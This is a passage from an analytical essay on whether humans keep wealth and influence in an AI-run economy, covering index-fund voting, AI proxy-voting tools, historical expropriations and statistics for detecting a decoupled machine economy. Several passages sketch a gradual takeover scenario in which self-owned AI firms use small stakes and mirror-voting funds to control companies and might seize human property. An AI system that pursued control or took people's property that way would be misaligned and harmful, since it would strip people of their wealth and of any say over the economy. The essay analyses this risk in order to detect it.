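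Barbara Novick, a co-founder of BlackRock, replied that critics can't agree on whether index funds have too much power or use it too little. She pointed out that directors won 94% of elections by more than 30 percentage points, so a single fund manager could hardly have changed the result. BlackRock also talked to more than 1,400 companies in a year. After it wrote to companies with fewer than two women on their boards, more than 120 companies added a woman in 2019, although Novick credits many shareholders for the change.

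The two criticisms are compatible, because a firm can have power and decline to use it. The 1,400 companies were also only about one in eight of those BlackRock held. Novick is right that few votes are close, but this is poor evidence that shareholders have control. If directors nearly always win easily, most elections give shareholders little to decide.

In *Mirror Voting*, Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026) recounted nearly 645,000 votes from 2005 to 2025 to test how much index funds' votes had mattered. If the funds had abstained, 1,996 results would have changed, or about 0.3%. Only 12 would have changed if the funds had copied the proportions in which everyone else voted. The effect of copying is stated more cautiously in the paper's abstract, as under half a percent and possibly much less, depending on the method. The recount also assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way,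 but managers who knew that a quarter of the votes would never go against them might have made different proposals.

### Offering savers the vote

Since 2023 Vanguard has let some savers choose how the fund votes their portion of its shares. They pick a policy from a short menu rather than voting on each company. Vanguard (2026) announced that participation had grown in a year from 82,000 investors to 507,000, who held $151 billion.

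Most of that growth came from offering the choice to more people. In Vanguard (2025), savers with nearly $9 billion of the eligible $264 billion, or 3.4%, had chosen a policy. In 2026 the eligible total was about $4 trillion, and participation was 3.8%. Vanguard estimates that about 22 million investors were eligible, of whom roughly 2% took part. Participation approached 10% in 2025 among clients who held the funds directly in Vanguard accounts, which suggests that some of the others never noticed the offer.

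Savers who did choose mostly deferred to the company's board or the fund. Weighted by money, 38% of choices went to a policy of following the board and 28% to the fund's existing policy. Another 22% went to a policy focused on shareholder wealth and 12% to one focused on environmental and social issues.

Yet Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that 85% of investors in a survey for Vanguard said it was important for fund managers to consider their preferences. Savers may want a say without wanting to do the work it involves. The nurse has an average of $20 in each company, so ignoring the menu is reasonable.

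Funds may soon vote less. In December 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, confirmed in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* that a management firm and an index fund can agree that the firm will always abstain or never vote. Shareholders are also submitting fewer proposals, with 789 in 2026, down from 951 the year before, according to Almazora. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) urges Congress to oppose the SEC's move to rescind the rule that governs these proposals.

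### Automating what is left

Software already makes many of the decisions about how savers' money is invested in companies. A robo-adviser is a program that asks a customer about her age, goals and tolerance for losses, then picks a mix of funds and keeps it in balance. An index fund buys whatever its index contains. Other funds use statistical models to choose shares. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, says many of these funds' managers consider shareholder voting irrelevant to their strategy.

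Voting took more human work, much of it done by proxy advisers, firms that research companies and recommend how to vote. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, told staff in a memo that it would stop using them in the United States. Reuters reported this from the memo itself in *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). According to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), an internal AI system called Proxy IQ would instead analyse data from more than 3,000 company meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers. Private Banker International reports that the memo described JPMorgan as the first major investment firm to drop outside advisers entirely.

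JPMorgan's portfolio managers still receive the recommendations, so the system does not make the final decision, but it is unclear how closely they check them. Novick counted about 31,500 questions on American shareholder ballots in one season. Spending ten minutes on each would take 5,250 hours, or between two and three years of one person's work. A large firm can pay for that, but ten minutes is not much time to find a mistake in a merger analysis.

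In a speech reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, Daly encouraged fund managers to try AI agents that could read hundreds of company filings and recommend votes at almost no cost, with people reviewing the results. He also complained that managers seldom override a proxy adviser's default recommendation because doing so takes effort. Managers could easily treat an AI system's recommendations the same way.

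Cheap AI analysis would weaken Bebchuk and Hirst's argument that fund managers spend too little on studying companies. The $10,000 that a manager might spend on a company now buys about eight days of an employee's time, but it could pay for an AI system to closely read every document the company publishes. Their argument that managers defer to chief executives for fear of offending them would still hold, since managers could instruct an AI system to be just as deferential. If most funds relied on the same AI model, its blind spots would affect most votes, and the problem would be worse if that model also ran the companies.

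### Market returns for people who did nothing

Index-fund savers have received almost exactly what the market earned, less a fee that averaged 0.09% at Vanguard in 2019, or $9 a year on the nurse's $10,000. They didn't need to understand the companies, vote or even know what they owned. Some investors have bought shares with no voting rights at all, such as those sold to the public by Snap, which makes Snapchat. These examples support the view that people could keep benefiting from firms they don't run, and they cover many more people than the Dutch East India Company's shareholders.

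The fact that a fund matched its index doesn't show that the firms in it did as well as they could have. Bebchuk and Hirst ask readers to imagine that tougher oversight would raise the value of all the Big Three's holdings by 5%. Savers would have no way to notice that they were missing this gain, because comparing their fund with the index shows only that the two matched.

The savers also benefited, without paying for it, from other investors who studied the companies, sold shares in bad ones and sometimes tried to replace the directors. These investors' trades set the prices at which index funds buy. Managers also owned shares, and courts could take their money or send them to prison for fraud. An AI manager might not be deterred by either threat, and fewer investors might study the companies as more money moves into index funds.

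If index funds copy everyone else's votes, an investor needs fewer shares to control a company as the funds' holdings grow. When index funds hold a quarter of the shares, an investor needs a little over half of the other three quarters, or about 38% of all the shares, to be sure of winning every vote. When they hold 90%, just over 5% is enough. A self-owned firm could hold that 5%, and the index funds would then automatically cast the votes of millions of human savers the same way. The past twenty years of voting provide no test of that case.

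A worried saver can still sell, the one decision that managers and funds don't make for her. This works well for one person because somebody else will buy, but it can't work for everyone at once, because people as a group could get out of AI-run firms only by selling to AI owners.

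## Whether wealth has lasted for owners without work or political power

Index-fund savers can safely ignore the companies they own, partly because most of them have jobs and can vote. People living on dividends from AI-run firms might eventually have neither useful work nor much influence over the government. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they could well lose their property, because groups that stayed rich after losing power have often lost their wealth later. He gives no examples, but there are many historical cases to check his claim against.

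### Monks and samurai

In 1535 England and Wales had 825 monasteries. Together with the cathedrals and parish churches, they owned about a third of the land, according to *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015). Patrons had founded some 600 monasteries in the century after the Norman conquest, so by 1535 many monasteries had kept their land for about 400 years.

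Henry VIII made himself head of the Church in 1534 and ordered a survey of its income. Between 1536 and 1540 Parliament transferred every monastery to the Crown. Many monks and nuns left peacefully and received pensions. The king had planned to keep the land, but he needed money for a war with France and soon sold it, mostly at 20 times its yearly income.

The heads of the largest monasteries sat in the House of Lords, so they still had some political power. But they had no soldiers, and many people who might have defended them stood to gain from the sale of their land. The buyers often included stewards and rent collectors who had worked for the monks.

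Assadi expects the seizure of one group's property to frighten other owners into investing less. That doesn't seem to have happened after the monasteries lost their land. In Devon, the number of land sales tripled in the years immediately afterwards. Heldring and colleagues find that parishes with former monastic land later had higher wheat yields, more agricultural patents and more textile mills than other parishes, which they attribute to more flexible leases. A comparison between English parishes can't show whether fear held back the whole country. Still, the buyers evidently didn't expect to lose their land too, perhaps because they didn't belong to the group that had been targeted.

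Japan's samurai are a closer match for people in an AI economy because they had lost their work as well. They made up about 5% of the population, had ruled the country since 1603 and lived on hereditary stipends. The government that took over in 1868 ended their monopoly on political and military power and created a conscript army in 1873. Stipends still made up a quarter to a third of government spending.

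In 1876, as Basco and Tang, in *The Samurai Bond*, describe, the government forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for bonds worth 174 million yen. The exchange rate depended on the size of the stipend:

| Yearly stipend (yen) | Value of bonds (yen) | Interest rate | Share of income kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 5% | 25% |
| 1,500 | 11,250 | 5% | 38% |
| 120 | 1,320 | 6% | 66% |
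| 20 | 280 | 7% | 98% |

Samurai rioted, and a rebellion in 1877 failed. The government's yearly payments fell 63%, from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million. High inflation then reduced what the interest could buy. However, the government finished redeeming the bonds in 1906, and many samurai invested the money. By 1879, they and the nobility had supplied 76% of the capital in Japan's national banks.

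The samurai lost much of their income within eight years of losing power. The poorest kept nearly all of theirs, perhaps partly because most of the new government's leaders came from samurai families.

### Inflation, decrees and expulsion

Other owners lost far more, including some who could vote.

| Owners | Political power | Means and time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of German government bonds, 1923 | Could vote in Germany | Inflation over nine years, by far the worst in the last two | Practically everything |
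| French holders of Russian bonds, 1918 | None in Russia | One decree | Everything, apart from a small settlement in the 1990s |
| Landlords in Japan, late 1940s | Little under the American occupation | Forced sales over about three years | Most of their rented land, in return for bonds that inflation made almost worthless |
| Landlords in Taiwan, 1953 | Little under rulers from the mainland | Forced sales under one law | Most of their rented land, in return for two and a half years' harvest |
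| Uganda's Asians, 1972 | Almost none | An order to leave within 90 days | Nearly everything, though a later government returned some property |

According to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, the country's war debt of 154 billion marks was worth 15.4 pfennigs on the day Germany introduced a new currency in November 1923. A family's 100,000 marks in war bonds were worth a ten-millionth of a new mark.

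Inflation wiped out the value of the war bonds without any court having to take them away. Braun explains in *Inflation, 1914-1923* that the winners were borrowers, including the state, businesses and farmers, who could easily pay off their debts. A rentier who owned a mortgaged factory might therefore have gained while one who held war bonds lost everything.

Creditors' votes later helped them recover a little. They organized, and in 1925 a law restored a quarter of the original value of many mortgages, though much less of the value of government bonds. To get similar help, a retired bondholder in an AI economy would need a government that still responded to her vote.

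Rich Germans as a group lost a great deal but stayed rich. Albers, Bartels and Schularick (2026) report in *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895–2021* that the wealthiest 1% owned close to half of all wealth in 1895 and about 26% in recent years. In between, Germany went through two world wars, hyperinflation, three currency reforms and division. The richest 1% today may not be descended from the richest 1% in 1895, so these figures can't show how many families kept their fortunes.

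### Families, colleges and courts

Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched surnames in a 1427 tax survey of Florence with tax records from 2011. People whose surname ranked at the 90th percentile for wealth in 1427 had about 12% more real wealth in 2011 than those whose surname ranked at the 10th. When surnames are ranked by 1427 earnings instead, the difference in 2011 earnings is 5%.

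Remarkably, some of the original advantage remains after 584 years, but most of it has gone. Barone and Mocetti estimate that a family whose ancestors were 1% richer is 0.02–0.03% richer today. At the upper estimate, a family whose ancestors were 44 times as rich as another's in 1427 would be about 12% richer today (44^0.03 ≈ 1.12). Marriage, division among heirs and bad luck could have eroded the advantage without anyone seizing the family's wealth.

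The Florentines didn't just live off their wealth either. Lawyers, bankers, doctors and goldsmiths in Florence today are more likely than other residents to have surnames that were common in the same occupation in 1427. Members of the city's guilds also had considerable political influence in the 15th century. Their descendants could rebuild a lost fortune by working.

The Oxford and Cambridge colleges are a better example of property that lasted. Like monasteries, they relied largely on rents from donated land, and in 1545 Parliament gave Henry VIII the power to dissolve them too. He spared them and founded Trinity College, Cambridge, the next year. Cardinal Wolsey had earlier closed about twenty monasteries to pay for an Oxford college and a school in Ipswich.

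But the colleges did useful work by training clergy and officials whom the Crown needed. They also had political power, because each university elected its own members of Parliament from 1604 to 1950. Their survival is therefore little evidence of whether wealth lasts for owners without work or political power.

Germany's princes are a closer example of owners without work or political power. They lost their thrones in 1918 but kept strong claims to their estates, and courts often sided with them. In a 1926 referendum, 14.5 million people voted to confiscate the property without compensation. The proposal failed because it needed the support of half the electorate, or about 20 million people. The princes still had the support of judges, churches and conservative parties.

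Courts have also protected minorities. White South Africans gave up their monopoly on political power in 1994, yet a 2017 government audit found that they still owned 72% of the farmland held by individuals. The constitution requires compensation for expropriation, and the government has generally obeyed the courts. White South Africans also run many businesses and pay a lot of tax, so ruining them would be expensive.

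In neighbouring Zimbabwe, white farmers kept most of their land for two decades after majority rule began in 1980. From 2000 the government backed a campaign that took nearly all of it within a few years. A regional court ruled for the farmers in 2008, but the government ignored the ruling. Doing useful work didn't protect the farmers, even though driving them out badly damaged the economy.

Foreigners who own American shares can't vote there, but their home governments can retaliate if the United States takes their property, and American companies want their money. French holders of Russian bonds also had a powerful government behind them, but it couldn't make the Bolsheviks pay.

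### How large the yearly risk has been

The average owner has done much better than most of these examples suggest. *The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870–2015* (Jordà, Knoll and colleagues, 2017) covers 16 countries that are now rich. After inflation, shares and housing each returned about 7% a year on average, and government bonds 2.5%. The compound return was lower, at 4.7% for shares and 6.6% for housing, because a loss takes a larger percentage gain to reverse. Someone who earned the compound return on shares and spent 4% of her wealth each year could have lived on it indefinitely.

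Those figures leave out a few years of hyperinflation, when prices were too unreliable to use, so the bond average excludes the German collapse of 1923. The figures do include the aftermath of Portugal's 1974 revolution, when shares in surviving companies lost 91% of their value in three years and the total value of the stock market fell by 98%.

Jordà and colleagues don't estimate the risk of expropriation, but their data allow a rough guess for shares. The data cover 1,767 country-years, each being one country observed for one year. Portugal's crash is one near-total loss. Japan's collapse after the Second World War may be another, though the stock exchange was closed and nobody could estimate the returns for 1946–47. Counting both gives a risk of about 0.1% a year.

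The sample leaves out Russia and China, where revolutions wiped out private shareholders. Including both from 1870 until their revolutions doubles the estimate to about 0.2%. Adding Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Yugoslavia and Cuba raises it to about 0.5%. The last figure is probably too high, since it includes countries chosen only because their owners lost everything and leaves out others, such as Canada, where owners didn't.

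Even a risk of 0.1–0.5% a year adds up over time. Owners who lose 1% of their holdings every year have about 37% (0.99^100) left after a century. The table leaves out any growth in the value of what they keep.

| Yearly risk | Left after 100 years | Left after 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.6% | practically nothing |

The 37% can mean two different things. If seizures strike different owners at different times, people as a group keep 37% of their holdings. If a single seizure would take everything from everyone, 37% is the chance that they lose nothing. An index fund helps with the first kind of risk but not the second.

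For a large group of owners, investment returns can easily outweigh a 1% yearly loss. Shares that return 4.7% a year would still grow by about 3.6% a year after the loss. But the loss is more serious when people compete with self-owned firms. In the example where people lose their majority of all wealth after 115 years, they would lose it after about 35 years if the firms also seized and kept 1% of human wealth each year.

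The 500-year column may matter even for a single owner, because Mowshowitz expects medicine in such a world to have solved ageing, so the same person could face the risk for centuries. If her risk of losing her property were 1% a year, her chance of still owning it after 500 years would be less than one in a hundred.

### War and taxes

The risk has varied over time. Jordà and colleagues find that, in the periods they studied, returns on wealth failed to exceed economic growth only in or around wars. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have nearly always come with mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague. Rentiers generally did well in peacetime, but few could expect peace to last a century.

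Taxes can also shrink a fortune without seizure. Piketty (2025), in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, argues that a society's property system depends on political choices and the balance of power between social groups. He notes that top income tax rates in the largest economies reached 80–90% for much of the 20th century.

Suppose a rentier earns a 7% return on her wealth, pays 80% of that return in tax and spends 3% of her wealth each year. Her return after tax is 1.4%, so her wealth shrinks by 1.6% a year and only a fifth is left after a century. That is worse than a 1% risk of expropriation. Most rentiers paid much less tax, because the top rates applied only to very high incomes and governments often taxed capital gains more lightly.

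### Who is missing from the records

Both the reassuring and the alarming evidence leave people out. Data from countries that were rich in 2015 can overstate what an investor in 1900 could have expected, because she didn't know which countries those would be and might well have bought Russian bonds. Stock indexes can create the same bias within a country by following only companies that survived. Jordà and colleagues cite estimates that this typically exaggerates returns by 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year, and they mostly use indexes that avoid it. An error of one point a year is as large as the effect of a 1% yearly risk of losing everything.

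Fewer than half of the Florentine surnames from 1427 had a match in the 2011 records. Some families had died out or left, and privacy rules hid the rarest names. After running several tests, Barone and Mocetti doubt that the missing families explain their results, but they can't rule it out.

The cases of loss have the opposite bias, because historians write more about dramatic events, such as those involving monasteries and expulsions, than about owners who were left alone. The samurai lost income eight years after losing power, and Portuguese shareholders lost nearly everything within three years of a revolution. But a risk calculated only from such cases would be far too high, because it leaves out counterexamples such as Germany's princes and white South Africans.

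The national averages come mostly from countries where owners had votes, jobs or friends in government, so they probably understate the risk to owners who have none of these. For such owners, 1% a year is a reasonable illustrative figure, but it could easily be several times too low.

### Family, soldiers and a second start

The soldiers and officials who could seize the wealth of past rentiers were fellow humans, and often came from the same families. AIs would have no such ties to human owners.

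The land reforms in Japan and Taiwan suggest that owners are safer when they have ties to the people in power. Japanese politicians prepared a mild reform after the war, and the American occupation demanded a much stronger one. Taiwan's government had recently arrived from the mainland, and its leaders owned little land on the island. In both places the people in charge could break up estates without hurting their own relatives. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since both governments also feared communism, which gave them another reason for reform. But AI systems would be even more distant from human owners than these governments were from landowners.

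Many past owners who lost their wealth could also start again. Former samurai became bankers, teachers and policemen, and many of the Ugandan Asians who reached Britain with almost nothing built successful businesses. In a fully automated economy, someone who lost her shares would have no wages to save, so the same loss would do far more lasting harm.

One reason for hope is that several of these governments took property because they were desperate for money. Henry VIII had a war to pay for, and Japan's new government was spending up to a third of its budget on stipends. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, by contrast, giving everyone as many manufactured goods as they have now would take less than 0.1% of output, so cutting people off would save very little. Land, which was most of what the monasteries had, would still be worth taking because its price would rise with the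 economy.

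## Measuring how much output serves people

An economy could stop serving people while everyone obeyed the law and growth looked excellent. This would be much harder to notice than Henry VIII's seizure of the English monasteries, so it matters which statistics would reveal it.

GDP would not show how much output serves people, because it counts a $1 billion data centre and a $1 billion hospital the same. It also leaves out intermediate goods, and so most trade between firms. A self-sustaining loop of AI-run firms would consist largely of such trade.

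In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell adds that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians weight the growth of each good by its price, but a new good has no earlier price. If most new products were useful only to machines, people could learn very little about their own lives from the growth rate.

### Three simple shares

Household consumption as a share of GDP looks like a better guide, but it can fall because a country is investing in higher consumption later. Suppose a country consumes 70 of an output of 100 and grows by 3% a year. If it cuts consumption to 60, invests the difference and grows by 6% instead, consumption overtakes its old path in the sixth year and keeps pulling ahead. A decoupled economy could look the same for the first five years. A steady share isn't fully reassuring either, because a thousand owners could be doing all the buying.

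The investment share has similar problems. According to The Diff's *The Supply Chain View of the World*, almost any piece of infrastructure in China around 1980 was worth repairing or rebuilding, so holding down wages to pay for investment brought good returns. Good projects are harder to find now, but the investment continues, so the share can be high whether or not the returns are good.

The measured labour share depends partly on how people report their income for tax. The blogger Noah Smith describes work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who argue that much of its long fall in the United States may be a statistical effect of tax changes. If a dentist who owns her practice cuts her salary from $200,000 to $120,000 and takes the other $80,000 as profit because the tax is lower, the measured labour share falls, although she is doing the same work for the same money.

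### Following output to its last buyer

Input–output tables include the trade between firms. The economist Wassily Leontief published the first ones for the United States in 1936. Each row shows an industry's sales and each column its purchases, as Wilse-Samson explains in *How It All Fits Together*.

Take an economy with three industries. Replacements for worn-out equipment count as ordinary inputs here, so "new capital" means only additions.

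| Seller | To food firms | To machine firms | To computing firms | To households | New capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Machines | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Computing | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

Households buy no machines, but they eat food that machines helped to produce. Let *m* and *c* be the fractions of machine and computing output that end in household consumption. For food the fraction is 1. A fifth of machines go to food firms, a tenth to machine firms and three tenths to computing firms, so

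*m* = 0.2 + 0.1*m* + 0.3*c*

Households buy three tenths of computing directly, and food firms buy another tenth, so

*c* = 0.4 + 0.2*m* + 0.2*c*

The solution is 42% for machines and 61% for computing. The rest becomes new capital.

Now suppose the machine and computing industries grow tenfold, while food production and everything households buy stay the same.

| Seller | To food firms | To machine firms | To computing firms | To households | New capital | Total |
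|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 20 | 200 | 400 | 0 | 380 | 1,000 |
| Computing | 10 | 400 | 300 | 30 | 260 | 1,000 |

The fractions drop to 7.5% for machines and 10% for computing. Final demand has quadrupled, from 190 to 770, but people get what they got before. Final demand excludes trade within and between the two growing industries, which has risen from 80 to 1,300.

In this example the consumption share falls from 68% to 17%, a drop that would be obvious without an input–output table. Tracing is more useful while the loop is still small. If other industries also sold households 20,000 of goods and services, made without machines or computing, the same change would lower the consumption share only from 99.7% to 96.9%. That could be mistaken for an ordinary fluctuation, but the traced fractions for machines and computing would fall as steeply as before.

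The results depend heavily on how the tracing treats capital. Conventional tables count all investment as a final use, so the tracing stops there. *Capital Flows in Global Value Chains* (Ding, 2021) instead treats the services of machines and buildings as inputs to what they help make, and finds that this more than doubles the estimated effect of productivity changes on welfare. *Endogenizing Capital in the Value-Added Analysis of Trade* (Ye, Miroudot and Meng) includes capital as an input when tracing trade between countries, which matters because so much AI hardware crosses borders.

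But following new capital indefinitely would make the method useless. Households are the only final destination for output in the example, so every dollar of it would eventually be counted as reaching them, even in the second table, where it might pass through dozens of firms first. A researcher could stop after, say, ten years and count whatever hadn't reached a household by then as unresolved.

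The tables also don't show who owns the firms. Finding that out would require separately tracing chains of shareholders. *Measures of the capital network of the U.S. economy* (Klemens, 2026) maps about 15 million ownership links among two million American companies and partnerships and their human investors, so it should be possible to look for chains that never reach a person.

### Can machines replace themselves?

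Trammell proposes tracing the supply chain in the other direction, dividing every supplier's costs between capital and labour to find how much of a dollar spent on a good ultimately goes to owners of capital and how much to workers. He calls the owners' part the network-adjusted capital share. At 100%, no stage of production would use paid human labour, and machines could reproduce themselves without people.

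The first table can illustrate this. Machine firms have 70 left after paying their suppliers. Suppose 35 of that goes to workers and 35 to owners. Computing firms have 50 left, of which workers get 10 and owners 40. The network-adjusted shares are then

*k*ₘ = 0.35 + 0.1*k*ₘ + 0.2*k*꜀

*k*꜀ = 0.40 + 0.3*k*ₘ + 0.2*k*꜀

which gives 55% for machines and 70% for computing. Although workers take only a fifth of the income earned inside computing firms, they get 30 cents of every dollar spent on computing, because people also build the machines.

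Trammell, Erik Brynjolfsson and Connacher Murphy track the actual figures in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. In July 2026, the network-adjusted share for electronics was flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any industry was also flat, and below a peak from earlier this century. In an earlier version of the page, Trammell summarized the economic data as showing "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation".

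Of the tracker's twelve indicators, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. One of those two is the ordinary capital share, but its rating is less dramatic than it sounds because the researchers compare recent data with what they would expect if each trend had stopped in 2010. A rise that began long before AI agents can therefore get a strong rating just by continuing. If Zidar and Zwick are right about taxes, part of the rise in the capital share also isn't real.

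Direct figures for the industry also show no surge in capital's share of the value of production, which fell from 34.0% in 2021 to 30.3% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Electronic Products*. For semiconductors and other components, the share was 17.4% in 2022, according to the bureau's *Capital Share for Manufacturing*. These figures don't divide the cost of purchased parts between capital and labour, and they stop before most of the data-centre boom.

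Trammell and Patel offer a cruder test that needs no supply-chain data. If machines could already multiply without more workers, each improvement in technology would permanently raise the growth rate, because the machines would multiply faster. But the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

A high network-adjusted share would still be ambiguous. At 95%, a loop might be nearly able to run without people, or it might depend completely on a few engineers nobody can replace. In the second case, the engineers' wages could rise as the loop grew, and the share would start to fall.

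Researchers can also look for self-sustaining growth in AI research alone. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report the share of their research spending that goes to computing, but warns that this share would also rise if chips became more expensive or training runs got bigger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) tentatively estimates from existing data that AI progress is below the threshold at which it would keep accelerating by itself. It also lists what AI companies would have to publish for a better estimate, including how much of their technical progress comes from AI.

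### What people get that GDP leaves out

People also benefit from things they don't pay for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2019 that the median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month. They proposed a measure called GDP-B, which adds such benefits to the national accounts. These benefits may be large. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) cites studies that find big gains for households from online shopping and good internet access.

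The main objection to GDP-B is that it relies on how much money people would demand to give something up, which is a doubtful measure of how much good it does them. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted money to leave TikTok on their own, but on average would have paid to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. GDP-B could also rise while necessities became harder to afford, as long as free entertainment kept improving.

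Some of the harms are missing from GDP too. FT Alphaville points out that when a company replaces its billing department with a chatbot, the accounts record higher productivity but omit the hours customers spend sorting out their own bills.

The Genuine Progress Indicator is designed to measure how much economic activity benefits people. It starts from household consumption, reduces it when incomes are unequal, adds the value of housework and volunteering, and subtracts harms such as pollution, crime and commuting. Machines that produced only for other machines would add little to the indicator, and their pollution would lower it. However, some versions also add net investment, which would include the machines' data centres.

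The indicator's weakness is that somebody has to choose a price for an hour of housework or a lost wetland, whereas the household consumption it starts from is money that people spent. The economist Eric Neumayer argued that its best-known result, that welfare stopped rising decades ago while GDP kept growing, depends heavily on debatable choices about how to value pollution and used-up resources.

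Neither measure would reliably reveal absolute disempowerment, because a national total can rise while some people can't heat their homes. It would be simpler to check whether the poorest households can still afford food, energy and housing.

### The data-centre boom

American spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Yet the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending is 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and he assumes that 75% of the extra is imported, which leaves roughly 0.3% for American producers. The effect rises to about 0.6% if the increase in share prices that came with the boom is included. Both estimates come from simulations with one model, which the Federal Reserve uses.

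A much larger number circulated a year earlier, when Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, although they made up only 4% of GDP. That calculation didn't subtract imports or account for what else would have grown without the boom. Furman said at the time that, without it, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half the lost growth. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) find that the boom's contribution to growth in 2025 looks considerably smaller after subtracting imports.

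Neither 0.3% nor 92% measures decoupling. The 0.3% figure is small mainly because other countries make the chips, whose value counts towards those countries' GDP. It would be just as small if every chip were used by a firm with no human customers.

Household purchases are more informative. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026, while GDP grew at 3.4%. Although investment in computers and related equipment grew by 37.4%, consumer spending outpaced the economy as a whole, which is the opposite of decoupling.

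The boom may have displaced other investment instead. Home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the same quarter, and Rainey says data centres displaced it. Furman finds that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Fewer new houses could eventually leave people worse off, although high interest rates slow home building in ordinary booms too.

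A self-sustaining machine loop would have to pay for its own growth, but the money behind the boom also comes largely from outside any such loop. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns most of its revenue from advertisements shown to people. In July 2026 it reported that its free cash flow, the cash left after paying for operations and investment, had turned negative, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

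*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that consumers and firms are adopting AI quickly, but most firms use it little or not at all, and its effects on jobs and productivity have been small. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but overall productivity grew by only 0.07% after adjusting for how hard firms were working their existing staff and equipment, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

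Payments between AI agents would be a more direct sign, but national accounts don't record whether a person or a program decided to buy something. Payment totals would also be easy to misread. Two agents that pass the same dollar back and forth a million times make $1 million of payments without producing anything, and an agent that books its owner's holiday is spending on a person's behalf.

These figures show an exceptionally large but otherwise ordinary investment boom. They can't rule out decoupling later, because a loop that eventually no longer involved people would probably begin with the same purchases of chips and buildings.

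### Readings that would count as a warning

| Warning | How it could be a false alarm |
|---|---|
| The fraction of machine and computing output that reaches households falls for ten years while both industries grow | Firms are building something that takes longer to pay off, as railways did |
| The network-adjusted capital share approaches 100% in electronics, machinery and mining | A shortage raises owners' profits, but production needs as many workers as before |
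| Household consumption per person stagnates while GDP grows quickly | A war takes up the output, people save more by choice, or free services replace things they used to buy |
| AI firms pay for their expansion mostly by selling to one another | Their customers sell to people a few steps further along |
| A growing part of company profits belongs to chains of owners that never reach a person | The chains end in charities or foreign funds whose human beneficiaries are missing from the records |
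| Payments between AI agents grow much faster than sales to people | The agents are passing the same money around or shopping for their owners |

An ordinary, harmless investment boom could set off several of these warnings at once. The network-adjusted capital share helps check for this, because a boom that needs more workers as well as more machines would not necessarily raise it. A chip shortage could still raise the share by increasing owners' profits, but new factories should bring those profits down within a few years. If the share stayed near 100% after chip prices had fallen, and less and less of the machines' output reached households, an investment boom would no longer be a good explanation.
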